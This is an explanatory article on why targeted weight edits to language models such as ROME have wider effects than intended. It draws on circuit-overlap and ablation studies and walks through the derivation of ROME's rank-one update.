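# Why targeted weight edits to language models have wider effects than intended

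## What a weight edit is and what it is meant to leave alone

Model editing means changing a small part of a trained language model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model answers one thing differently and everything else as before. Developers want this because models learn false statements from their training text and true statements go out of date. Retraining a whole model to correct one sentence would take disproportionate effort. Researchers often edit single facts because it is easy to check whether the answer has changed.

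In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used the editing method ROME to make GPT-2-medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million weights, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They chose a false fact so that the new answer would clearly come from the edit and not from training. The edit also changed how the model completed unrelated sentences. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then continued with "Obama was born in", the edited model answered "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's scores for words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call this problem "loud facts".

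The edit was meant to change a fact about one museum, but it also changed the model's answer about Obama's birthplace. Explaining how this could happen requires a little background on how the model works.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design also used in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). GPT-2 turns each token into a long vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A final step converts the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write more than one token, the model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again.

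Each layer holds a set of attention heads and one MLP block. Both work by addition: they read the current vector at a token position, compute something, and add the result to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Every component adds its output to this sum, so all later layers can read that output unless a later component cancels it.

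Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one token can read only from that token and earlier ones. In "The Louvre is in", the model makes its prediction at "in", so attention has to carry information there from the position of "Louvre". Attention can do the same when "Obama was born in" follows a mention of the Louvre. An MLP block processes each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an attention head brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", where an MLP block combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

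Inside the MLP block are two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The first matrix, $W_1$, expands the vector to many more dimensions. The second, $W_2$, brings it back to the width of the residual stream and produces the block's output. ROME changes this second matrix, called the down-projection matrix, in a single layer. Among newer models, Llama 3 adds a gating step, and DeepSeek-V3 divides its MLP blocks into many small "experts" and uses a router to pick a few for each token. GPT-2 has no router, so the same $W_2$ multiplies the vector at every position of every text the model processes, whether the text concerns the Louvre, Obama or a sorting algorithm.

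### What counts as a good edit

An editor must specify exactly what to change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the Louvre, is located in, Paris). A prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model supplies the object. An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation the same.

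Facts in this form have a direction, which limits what a single edit can do. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* reports the same for the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that placed the tower in Rome, a prompt that started from Rome instead of the tower got a continuation about the Colosseum, as if the model had not been edited.

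Researchers judge an edit on three properties. Efficacy is how reliably the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, so that "The Louvre is in" now leads to "Rome". Generalisation is how reliably it does so for rewordings, such as "The Louvre can be found in the city of". Specificity is how far the edit leaves everything else unchanged. For example, the model should still place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and complete "Obama was born in" as it did before. Some papers use the names reliability, generality and locality. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) defines locality as the share of irrelevant questions on which the edited model's answer matches the original model's, whether or not that answer is true, so an edit that accidentally corrected an unrelated mistake would score lower.

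Efficacy alone is easy to get, because a model can learn to repeat one sentence. The other two properties conflict. To cover many wordings, the edit has to respond to internal signals shared by many different sentences about the Louvre. But sentences about the Musée d'Orsay, or about French museums generally, will produce some of the same signals. An edit that responds only to a very exact pattern misses rewordings, but if the pattern is too loose, the model also places those other museums in Rome.

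Meng and colleagues ran into this problem when they edited GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight version of the model, by training one of its layers further on the new statement (fine-tuning). The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on nearly all the edit prompts and on 87.9% of rewordings. On prompts about nearby subjects, for which the old object was still right, it favoured the old object only 40.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. When Meng and colleagues limited how far the weights could move, the score for nearby subjects recovered to 70.3%, but the score for rewordings fell to 48.7%. The gap was wider in the larger model GPT-J, where fine-tuning without the limit scored 96.6% on rewordings and 10.3% on nearby subjects. ROME did well on both measures, but the prompts about nearby subjects never mention the edited subject, so they would miss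 errors like the Obama one, which a mention of the Louvre triggered.

Nobody can say very precisely which of a model's other answers an edit should leave alone. Someone who moves a landmark to Rome presumably wants some other answers to change too. On their project page, Meng and colleagues show a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It gives directions suited to Rome when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, and it suggests Roman sights when asked what is nearby. They reasonably count both answers as successes. But if an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, a higher score for "Vatican" counts as generalisation when the prompt is about what stands near the Louvre and as damage when it is about Obama, even though the change in score may be the same.

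### How researchers show that a part matters

Whether an edit to one part of a model will disturb another behaviour depends on whether that behaviour uses the part. Observing the part's activity is not enough to tell, because a vector may contain information that nothing later in the model uses. Researchers therefore interfere with the model, in one of two main ways, and look at how its output changes.

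The simpler way is ablation, which means switching a component off to see what breaks. Researchers replace its output with zeros or with its average output over many texts. The average is a little more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. If the model then fails at a task, the task depended on the component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that this method is imprecise. While the model completes "The Colosseum is in", its internal vectors reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation that disturbs any of these can spoil the answer, and the experimenter cannot tell which one was responsible. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In some cases, a "backup" attention head that normally contributes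 little to the task takes over when researchers disable the main one. One study found that such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and swaps in the saved vector at one MLP block. If "Paris" gains on "Rome", that block carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. The experimenter chooses what to test by choosing the pair of prompts, because whatever they share, such as the language and the kind of question, stays constant. Copying a vector from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't shows whether that vector is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way shows whether the answer depends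 on the original vector. The two tests can disagree, because restoring one component has no effect if the answer requires two, and breaking one has no effect if another can produce the answer alone. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in developing ROME, is a variant that corrupts the input with random noise instead of using a second prompt.

Both techniques change activations, the vectors that pass through the model during a run, but not its weights. A patch to one block at the word "Colosseum" changes one position in one run, while a change to the block's down-projection matrix is permanent and applies wherever the model uses the matrix. This is one reason to be cautious about inferring that a part that matters for the fact is the part to edit. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that even a causally validated account of a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over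 the behaviour.

### Other ways to change a model's answers

Retraining and full fine-tuning also change weights, but they can adjust all of them, usually by training on a large set of examples. They suit broad changes of behaviour but are expensive. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training, among their drawbacks. Fine-tuning and editing can overlap, as the single-layer fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL shows. An edit is distinguished by its aim, which is to make one specified change and alter as little else as possible.

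A second alternative is to keep new facts outside the core model. *Improving LLM-Based Fault Localization with External Memory and Project Context* (2025) describes methods of this kind, including SERAC, which store updated facts in a separate memory and retrieve them when the system runs. The original weights don't change, so the risk shifts to retrieval, where the system may fetch the Louvre's new address for an unrelated question. Different inputs can also use the same memory entries, just as they can use the same weights. *EngramEdit* (2026), which writes facts into a conditional memory, penalises large updates to entries that unrelated inputs are more likely to activate.

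Steering adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Researchers commonly compute the vector as the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, as *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) explains. Turning steering off restores the original model. Steering can have side effects too, which Ostermann and colleagues attribute to models storing several concepts in overlapping directions, so that steering along one also affects others.

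A line of algebra brings out how steering differs from a weight edit. For a layer that computes $Wh + b$ from an input $h$, *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes steering as

$$Wh + b + m v,$$

where $v$ is the chosen direction and $m$ its strength. If an editor instead changes the matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, the output becomes

$$Wh + b + \Delta W\,h.$$

Steering with a fixed $v$ and $m$ adds the same vector for every input. The edit adds $\Delta W\,h$, which depends on $h$, and it could not be specific without this dependence. Ideally, $\Delta W\,h$ would be large when $h$ comes from a mention of the Louvre and zero otherwise.

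But the same matrix also receives the vectors for the Eiffel Tower, for Obama, and for tasks unrelated to facts about places. How an edit meant to change one behaviour affects the others depends first on the extent to which they rely on the same weights.

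## How far different tasks depend on the same components

To test whether two tasks rely on the same weights, researchers can identify a circuit for each task, meaning a small set of model units that is causally responsible for the behaviour. They can then count the units the circuits share, and switch one circuit off to see whether performance on the other task drops. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did both for six tasks in five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

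The tasks look quite different. Addition has the model complete prompts such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =", and Boolean Logic has it evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Indirect object identification (IOI) uses sentences with two names. If Matthew and Robert had fun at school and Robert gave a ring to someone, the model should continue with "Matthew". CopyColors is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge consist of multiple-choice science exam questions.

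### Finding and testing the circuits

Li and Subramani took 1,000 prompts per task and paired each with a corrupted prompt that kept the form but changed the answer, for example a sum with different numbers. Patching components one at a time would take a separate run for each, so they estimated the effects instead. Their main method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), scores a component $c$ by

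$$\big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot \bar g_c,$$

where $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the component's outputs on the original and the corrupted prompt. The vector $\bar g_c$ is a gradient. It gives the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes with the component's output, averaged over five points between the two prompts. A component therefore gets a large score if its output differs between the prompts and the answer is sensitive to that difference. Li and Subramani repeated the work with a second method, RelP (relevance patching), which changes how the gradient is computed.

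Li and Subramani defined the circuit for a prompt as the top-scoring 10% of components, and the circuit for a task as the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with single MLP neurons, which are the entries of the expanded vector between an MLP block's two matrices. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks combined, and more than 229,000 neurons.

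They then tested two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur from prompt to prompt, which they measure as reuse: the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. It is specific if the task needs it more than it needs the circuits of other tasks. To test specificity, they set the outputs of a circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Writing $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is off, the specificity gap for $A$ is

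$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

Suppose removing the Addition circuit lowers a model's Addition score by 60 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 points on average. The gap is 5 points. A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit does on average.

Removing any large part of a network does some harm, even if the part is unrelated to the task. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated a control set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, drawn at random from outside the circuit. The table gives their results, with the accuracy lost beyond what ablating the control set caused shown as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

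| Units and method | Median reuse | Harm beyond the control set | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

A task uses much the same components from one prompt to the next, but other tasks use them too. By contrast, few individual neurons recur across a task's prompts, and removing a task's own neurons hurts its performance far more than removing another task's. When Li and Subramani replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros, the gaps between the effects of removing a task's own parts and another task's changed only modestly, to 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

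The component results are weaker than the averages suggest, though. Under RelP, the two Gemma models had gaps of about 13 points and the other three had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1, so no model was close to the average of 5.4. Removing RelP's component circuits also did little more harm than removing the control set of random components, so a small gap between circuits is poor evidence that tasks share anything important.

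The EAP-IG results are harder to interpret because each circuit takes up so much of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the Addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks would share at least 22, and removing that many would make the model fail at almost any task. Only two blocks remain outside the circuit, so no control set drawn from them can match it in size. The Llama and Qwen models are a better test because MLP blocks make up only a quarter to a half of each circuit. Their gaps under EAP-IG ranged from −0.6 to 2.7 points, which supports the main finding, although even these circuits contain more than half of the model's MLP blocks.

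### What the shared components are

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Each circuit contains so many MLP blocks that some overlap is unavoidable, but if the blocks in each circuit were chosen at random, only about three would be in all six.

The three heads seem to have general roles. One, in layer 15, directs about three quarters of its attention from the final position to the body of the prompt. It attends heavily to the digits in Addition, the truth values in Boolean Logic and the names in IOI. Another, in layer 9, attends to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. The third, in layer 4, directs most of its attention to the marker that opens the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do. This omission matters for editing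 because ROME changes a matrix inside an MLP block.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the components that both tasks use and those that only one uses, and ablated each set separately. They kept only components that appeared in the circuit of every prompt. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except Addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task mostly harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Li and Subramani suggest that these exclusive components are either noise from the attribution method or parts that contribute to the task but cannot support it alone.

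For addition, however, removing the components exclusive to it eliminated 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Whole components can therefore be fairly specific to a task, although the other five tasks showed no sign of this.

### Shared heads and shared algorithms

An earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), compared indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Medium with a task called Colored Objects, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. Of the 32 attention heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Merullo and colleagues interpreted overlap differently from the later work, concluding that the model solves the two tasks with largely the same algorithm.

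In Merullo and colleagues' account, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice in the IOI sentence. Inhibition heads use this to steer later "mover" heads away from Robert, and the mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. In Colored Objects, the repeated word is the object being asked about, so the mover heads use the repetition to find where to attend instead of what to avoid. The inhibition heads are active there too, but give no useful signal, and the model is right only 49.6% of the time. The researchers forced three inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours, along with a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads shifted their attention away from the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

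This repair is much better evidence for a common algorithm than the overlap figure alone. Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind cannot show whether a shared component reflects a common algorithm or is one that every task needs. The objection applies to the 78% overlap, but Merullo and colleagues also compared the two circuits with those of two less similar tasks. A task about plausible end years for fictional events shared 17% of its circuit with IOI and 22% with Colored Objects. A task about capital cities shared 25% with each. In GPT-2 Medium, at least, unrelated tasks do not all use the same heads.

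The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly count different components. In their main comparison, Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute their outputs, so the 78% could not include the blocks that make up most of Li and Subramani's shared core. Models also have far more heads than MLP blocks (Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads and 36 blocks), so different tasks can depend on different heads much more easily than on different blocks. In a preliminary look at larger models, Merullo and colleagues found that the two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads still did the same kind of job.

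The capital-city task is the one of these tasks most like recalling the facts that editors change. Given "The capital of France is", early and middle MLP blocks build a representation at the word "France", and later attention heads copy the capital from there to the end of the prompt. Four of the seven mover heads that do this copying are also used in IOI and Colored Objects.

### Looking inside the components

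Several recent studies support Li and Subramani's finding that smaller units are more specific. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks and six models. Ablating the neurons most important for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Models still wrote well-formed sentences after losing their physical-reasoning neurons, but they reasoned badly. Ablating their language neurons caused grammatical errors, though the models could still largely reason.

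Some neurons serve many tasks, and how many depends on the model. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) compares the most influential 0.5% of neurons on seven tasks. In two Gemma models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were common to the tasks, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the neurons for one task had almost no overlap with the rest. Researchers who want task-specific neurons often remove the common ones first. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that the neurons left after this step mainly affect their own task. Because the step selects for specificity, this result does not show that the tasks used separate neurons to begin with.

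Different tasks can also depend on the same features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features in Gemma 2 2B that became active together into modules for concepts such as China and relations such as "capital city". When they suppressed the module for one country and amplified the module for another, the model answered about the second country 96% of the time. After they ablated modules from the country task, accuracy stayed at or near 100% on other countries and relations and on a verb task, and fell to 93% on translation. Modules from the verb task were much less specific, and ablating them reduced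 accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

Before forming their modules, Deng and colleagues discarded every feature active on more than 1% of tokens. When they ablated such features, the model produced incoherent text. The modules for China and Nigeria may be separate from each other, but both depend on shared processing that the method leaves out.

Li and Subramani also tested features in Gemma 2 2B. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of baseline accuracy respectively, compared with −0.2% for component circuits. They were somewhat more consistent than neuron circuits, with an average reuse of 17.3% compared with 9.4%, but component circuits reached at least 91% on every task. On IOI, ablating the features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability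 of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

Low overlap between circuits can also be misleading, because two circuits with few connections in common may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept one copying task fixed and varied only how common the words in it were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked about as well on the other's words. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The ablation results for neurons therefore deserve more weight than the low overlap between neuron circuits.

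### Why tasks share components

Li and Subramani's first suggestion is that MLP blocks do general-purpose work that every task would need, such as turning tokens into a form that later layers can use. Deng and colleagues got incoherent text when they ablated widely active features, which fits this account. Training may favour reusing components across tasks, because a model that applies the same retrieval step to many kinds of text has less to learn and may generalise better.

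Superposition may also explain why different tasks depend on the same components. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Two tasks may therefore need the same block even when they rely on different features.

A simpler possibility is that a whole MLP block is too coarse a unit to compare. Two tasks could use entirely separate neurons in the same block, and the block would still count as shared. The neuron results make this plausible, but they exaggerate the difference between neurons and blocks, because the two kinds of ablation remove very different amounts. Ablating 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 blocks removes over 90% of its MLP neurons, whereas its neuron circuits contain less than 1% of them on average. As Li and Subramani enlarged the neuron circuits, the specificity gap shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP.

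Some of the overlap may also come from the attribution methods. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task scored 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In their larger models, Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the base model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower method, recovered 79–99%.

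Other work also suggests that circuit discovery is generally unstable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG selects significantly different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of prompts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), importance scores vary from input to input even with exact patching, at least in the small model GPT-2, though a stable core may remain. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits change with defensible analytic choices but are still more stable than random circuits of the same size. So the circuits contain real information, but the list of components in any one of them is only approximate. Method artefacts also cannot easily explain why EAP-IG circuits did so much more harm than their controls in the Llama and Qwen models.

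Whether an edit can avoid side effects depends on which of these explanations applies. If blocks are merely coarse units, a narrow enough edit could change one fact without affecting anything else in the block. If tasks rely on the same general-purpose signals, an edit that responds to those signals will affect all of those tasks. If the cause is superposition, an editor can reduce the overlap but may not be able to remove it. Existing experiments do not show how much each explanation contributes.

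### From ablation to edits

Li and Subramani write that methods which modify particular weight matrices "may affect other behaviors" if the same matrices support many tasks. They did not edit any model, and ablation can hardly support a stronger claim, since an edit changes a model much less than an ablation does.

Let $a$ be the vector that reaches the down-projection matrix $W_2$. Leaving out the bias, the block's output is $W_2 a$, and zero ablation removes it on every prompt. ROME instead adds a rank-one matrix to $W_2$, the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$, and the output becomes

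$$W_2 a + u\,(v^\top a).$$

The edit always changes the block's output along the direction $u$, by an amount that depends on how far $a$ points along $v$. If a task's vectors $a$ are perpendicular to $v$, the edit does not change the block's output for that task, even if the model would fail at the task without the block. If they point strongly along $v$, the edit may do considerable damage. An editor can't tell which case applies just from knowing that two tasks share a block.

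The ablations also removed whole circuits, often dozens of components at once, while ROME changes one matrix in one layer. A model that fails a task without 14 MLP blocks may still perform it well after a small change to one of them. None of the six tasks requires recalling a single stored fact, as completing "The Louvre is in" does, so the results provide little evidence about whether two facts, rather than two tasks, use the same parts of a block.

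Having specific neurons also doesn't guarantee a specific edit. In general, $v$ has an entry for every neuron in the block, and $v^\top a$ adds up contributions from all of them. The neurons that matter most for Addition may differ from those that matter most for the Louvre, but many neurons that matter little to either can still be active on both.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to editing because it changes weights. The researchers copied the weights of selected neurons from instruction-tuned models into the untuned versions, and tested whether the internal signals for six instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing in capitals, reappeared. The neurons they had located for one instruction usually restored that instruction's signal best and partly restored the others. Changes to weights inside shared blocks can therefore act mainly on one behaviour.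 But training had already adapted the selected neurons' weights to the instruction, and the researchers did not measure harm to unrelated abilities.

Side effects can also arise without the sharing that Li and Subramani measured. In the Obama example, the edit could have acted at the word "Louvre", and attention could have carried the result to the later sentence, so the error does not show that the two facts use the same block. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another explanation, in which edits do harm because some directions in a model's representations carry signals so weak that even a small change can swamp them.

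*EngramEdit* provides a more direct test, since it measures sharing and the results of edits on the same parameters. The method stores facts as vectors that the model looks up by short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, 433 facts (8.7%) shared at least one vector with another edited fact. These included 48 of the 49 facts for which the edit failed. They also did worse on rewordings, but their specificity was similar to that of the other facts. Sharing in this system mostly made edits interfere with one another, and did not noticeably increase their effect on unrelated prompts. However, a lookup table keeps most entries separate by design, unlike a down-projection matrix.

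## How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a weight matrix

ROME and its successor MEMIT treat the down-projection matrix as a memory that stores many pairs of vectors in the same weights. They calculate a change that adds a new pair while minimizing the total disturbance to the old ones.

### The matrix as an associative memory

This view is decades older than the transformer. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors in a single matrix. Each pair consists of a key $q_p$ and the datum $x_p$ that the key should bring back, and the matrix is the sum of their products:

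$$M = c\sum_p x_p\,q_p^\top .$$

Multiplying $M$ by one of the keys, $q_r$, gives

$$M q_r = c\,\lVert q_r\rVert^2 x_r + c\sum_{p\neq r}(q_p^\top q_r)\,x_p .$$

The first term is the correct datum, up to a scale factor. The second is a mixture of all the other data, each weighted by how closely its key aligns with $q_r$. Kohonen called this mixture crosstalk. It disappears if all the keys are perpendicular to one another.

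Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, found a better matrix, which returns every datum exactly as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. In a space of $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ keys can meet this condition. With more pairs than that, exact recall is generally impossible, and their matrix gives the approximation with the smallest total squared error.

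Meng and colleagues applied this idea to the down-projection matrix $W$. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W$ after the MLP block's nonlinearity, and the value $v = Wk$ is what the block adds to the residual stream. They treat $W$ as a solution to $WK \approx V$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so $W$ can store exact values for at most 6,400 independent keys. The model processes far more distinct inputs than that, so on this view the stored pairs interfere with one another even before any edit.

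Geva and colleagues had already described MLP blocks as memories in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They conjectured that each neuron responds to particular patterns in the text and adds its own vector to the output. Meng and colleagues instead treat the activity of all the neurons together as the key. The arithmetic is the same, but the two views suggest different edits. Knowledge Neurons, which follows the first view, changes the weights of about ten neurons or fewer, while ROME adjusts the weights of nearly every neuron in the block. When Meng and colleagues tried Knowledge Neurons on GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the original one on 28.7% of edit prompts, hardly more than the 22.2% before editing.

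*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) gives some theoretical support for reading a trained matrix as a memory. It shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as a key–value store of its training data. But training a language model minimises errors in predicting the next token, not squared errors at one layer, and Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ is already the least-squares optimum for some unknown set of pairs. The method doesn't need this assumption. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula from the goal of preserving the matrix's current outputs, whatever they represent. A successful ROME edit is therefore weak evidence that the matrix stored the old fact.

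### Choosing the key

To make GPT-2 XL complete "The Louvre is located in" with "Rome", ROME edits layer 18 of 48, a layer that Meng and colleagues chose with the help of causal tracing.

The first step is to find the key for the Louvre. ROME runs the model on text that ends with the subject and records the vector that reaches $W$ at the subject's last token. For "The Space Needle" that token is "le", the end of "Needle", where attention has already been able to gather the earlier parts of the name. Words before the subject also affect the vector, so ROME averages over several contexts:

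$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

Here $s$ is the subject and each $x_j$ is a short random prefix generated by the model. The implementation uses 20 prefixes, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10 tokens long. Leaving out the prefixes lowered ROME's combined score from 89.2 to 86.1, while using longer prefixes or more of them made almost no difference.

The resulting key depends on the subject and hardly at all on the relation. Attention in GPT-2 covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Louvre" is the same whether the words after it concern the museum's city, its architect or its opening date. The relation can come before the subject, as in "The architect of the Louvre", but the random prefixes do not include such phrases. The relation therefore affects the edit only through the value.

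### Fitting the value

No one knows in advance which output vector would make the model place the Louvre in Rome, so ROME searches for one. It keeps all the weights fixed, replaces the MLP block's output at "Louvre" with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big[o_* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\Vert\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big).$$

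$P$ stands for the original model's probabilities and $P_z$ for the probabilities after the replacement. The first term gets smaller as the new object $o_*$, "Rome", becomes more likely after the edit prompt $p$. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions with and without $z$ after the prompt $p'$, "The Louvre is a". The search runs for at most 20 steps, and its final vector is $v_*$.

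The penalty is meant to keep the Louvre a museum in the model's output while the edit changes its location. It works only partly. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one text it generated described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. They call this "essence drift". The penalty applies only to the words that follow one prompt, so it can't preserve everything else the model associates with the subject. The objective contains nothing about who designed the Louvre or what hangs in it.

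The search also fits $v_*$ to the rest of the network. The gradient runs from the word "Rome" at the end of the prompt back through every layer above layer 18, so the search looks for a vector that makes those layers, with their current weights, produce "Rome" after this one prompt. That vector might represent the museum's location, or it might just make the word "Rome" more likely in general, since either would lower the first term.

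One of Meng and colleagues' examples suggests that an edit can make a word likely without settling what it means. They changed the object of a statement about what Frank Jakobsen plays to "pastoral". In the source data this means pastoral music, but the prompt doesn't make that clear. The edited GPT-2 XL wrote about Jakobsen's "pastoral novels", and the edited GPT-J described him grazing livestock in meadows. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the word.

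### Inserting the pair

What remains is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise does its old job as well as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_* = v_* .$$

If the old matrix is the least-squares solution for the stored pairs, it satisfies

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top .$$

To handle the constraint, Meng and colleagues introduce a vector of unknowns $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier) and minimise

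$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k_* - v_*).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top .$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix removes $V$, which nobody knows. Writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, what is left is

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top .$$

Since $C$ is symmetric, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives ROME's update:

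$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top .$$

Putting this into the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ fixes the remaining unknown:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the output the editor wants and the output the matrix gives now. In the rank-one form $u\,v^\top$ used earlier, $\Lambda$ is the column vector $u$ and $C^{-1}k_*$ is the vector $v$. The down-projection matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. These two vectors have 8,000 entries between them, but their product generally changes all 10.24 million weights. For any other key $k$, the block's output shifts by

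$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k .$$

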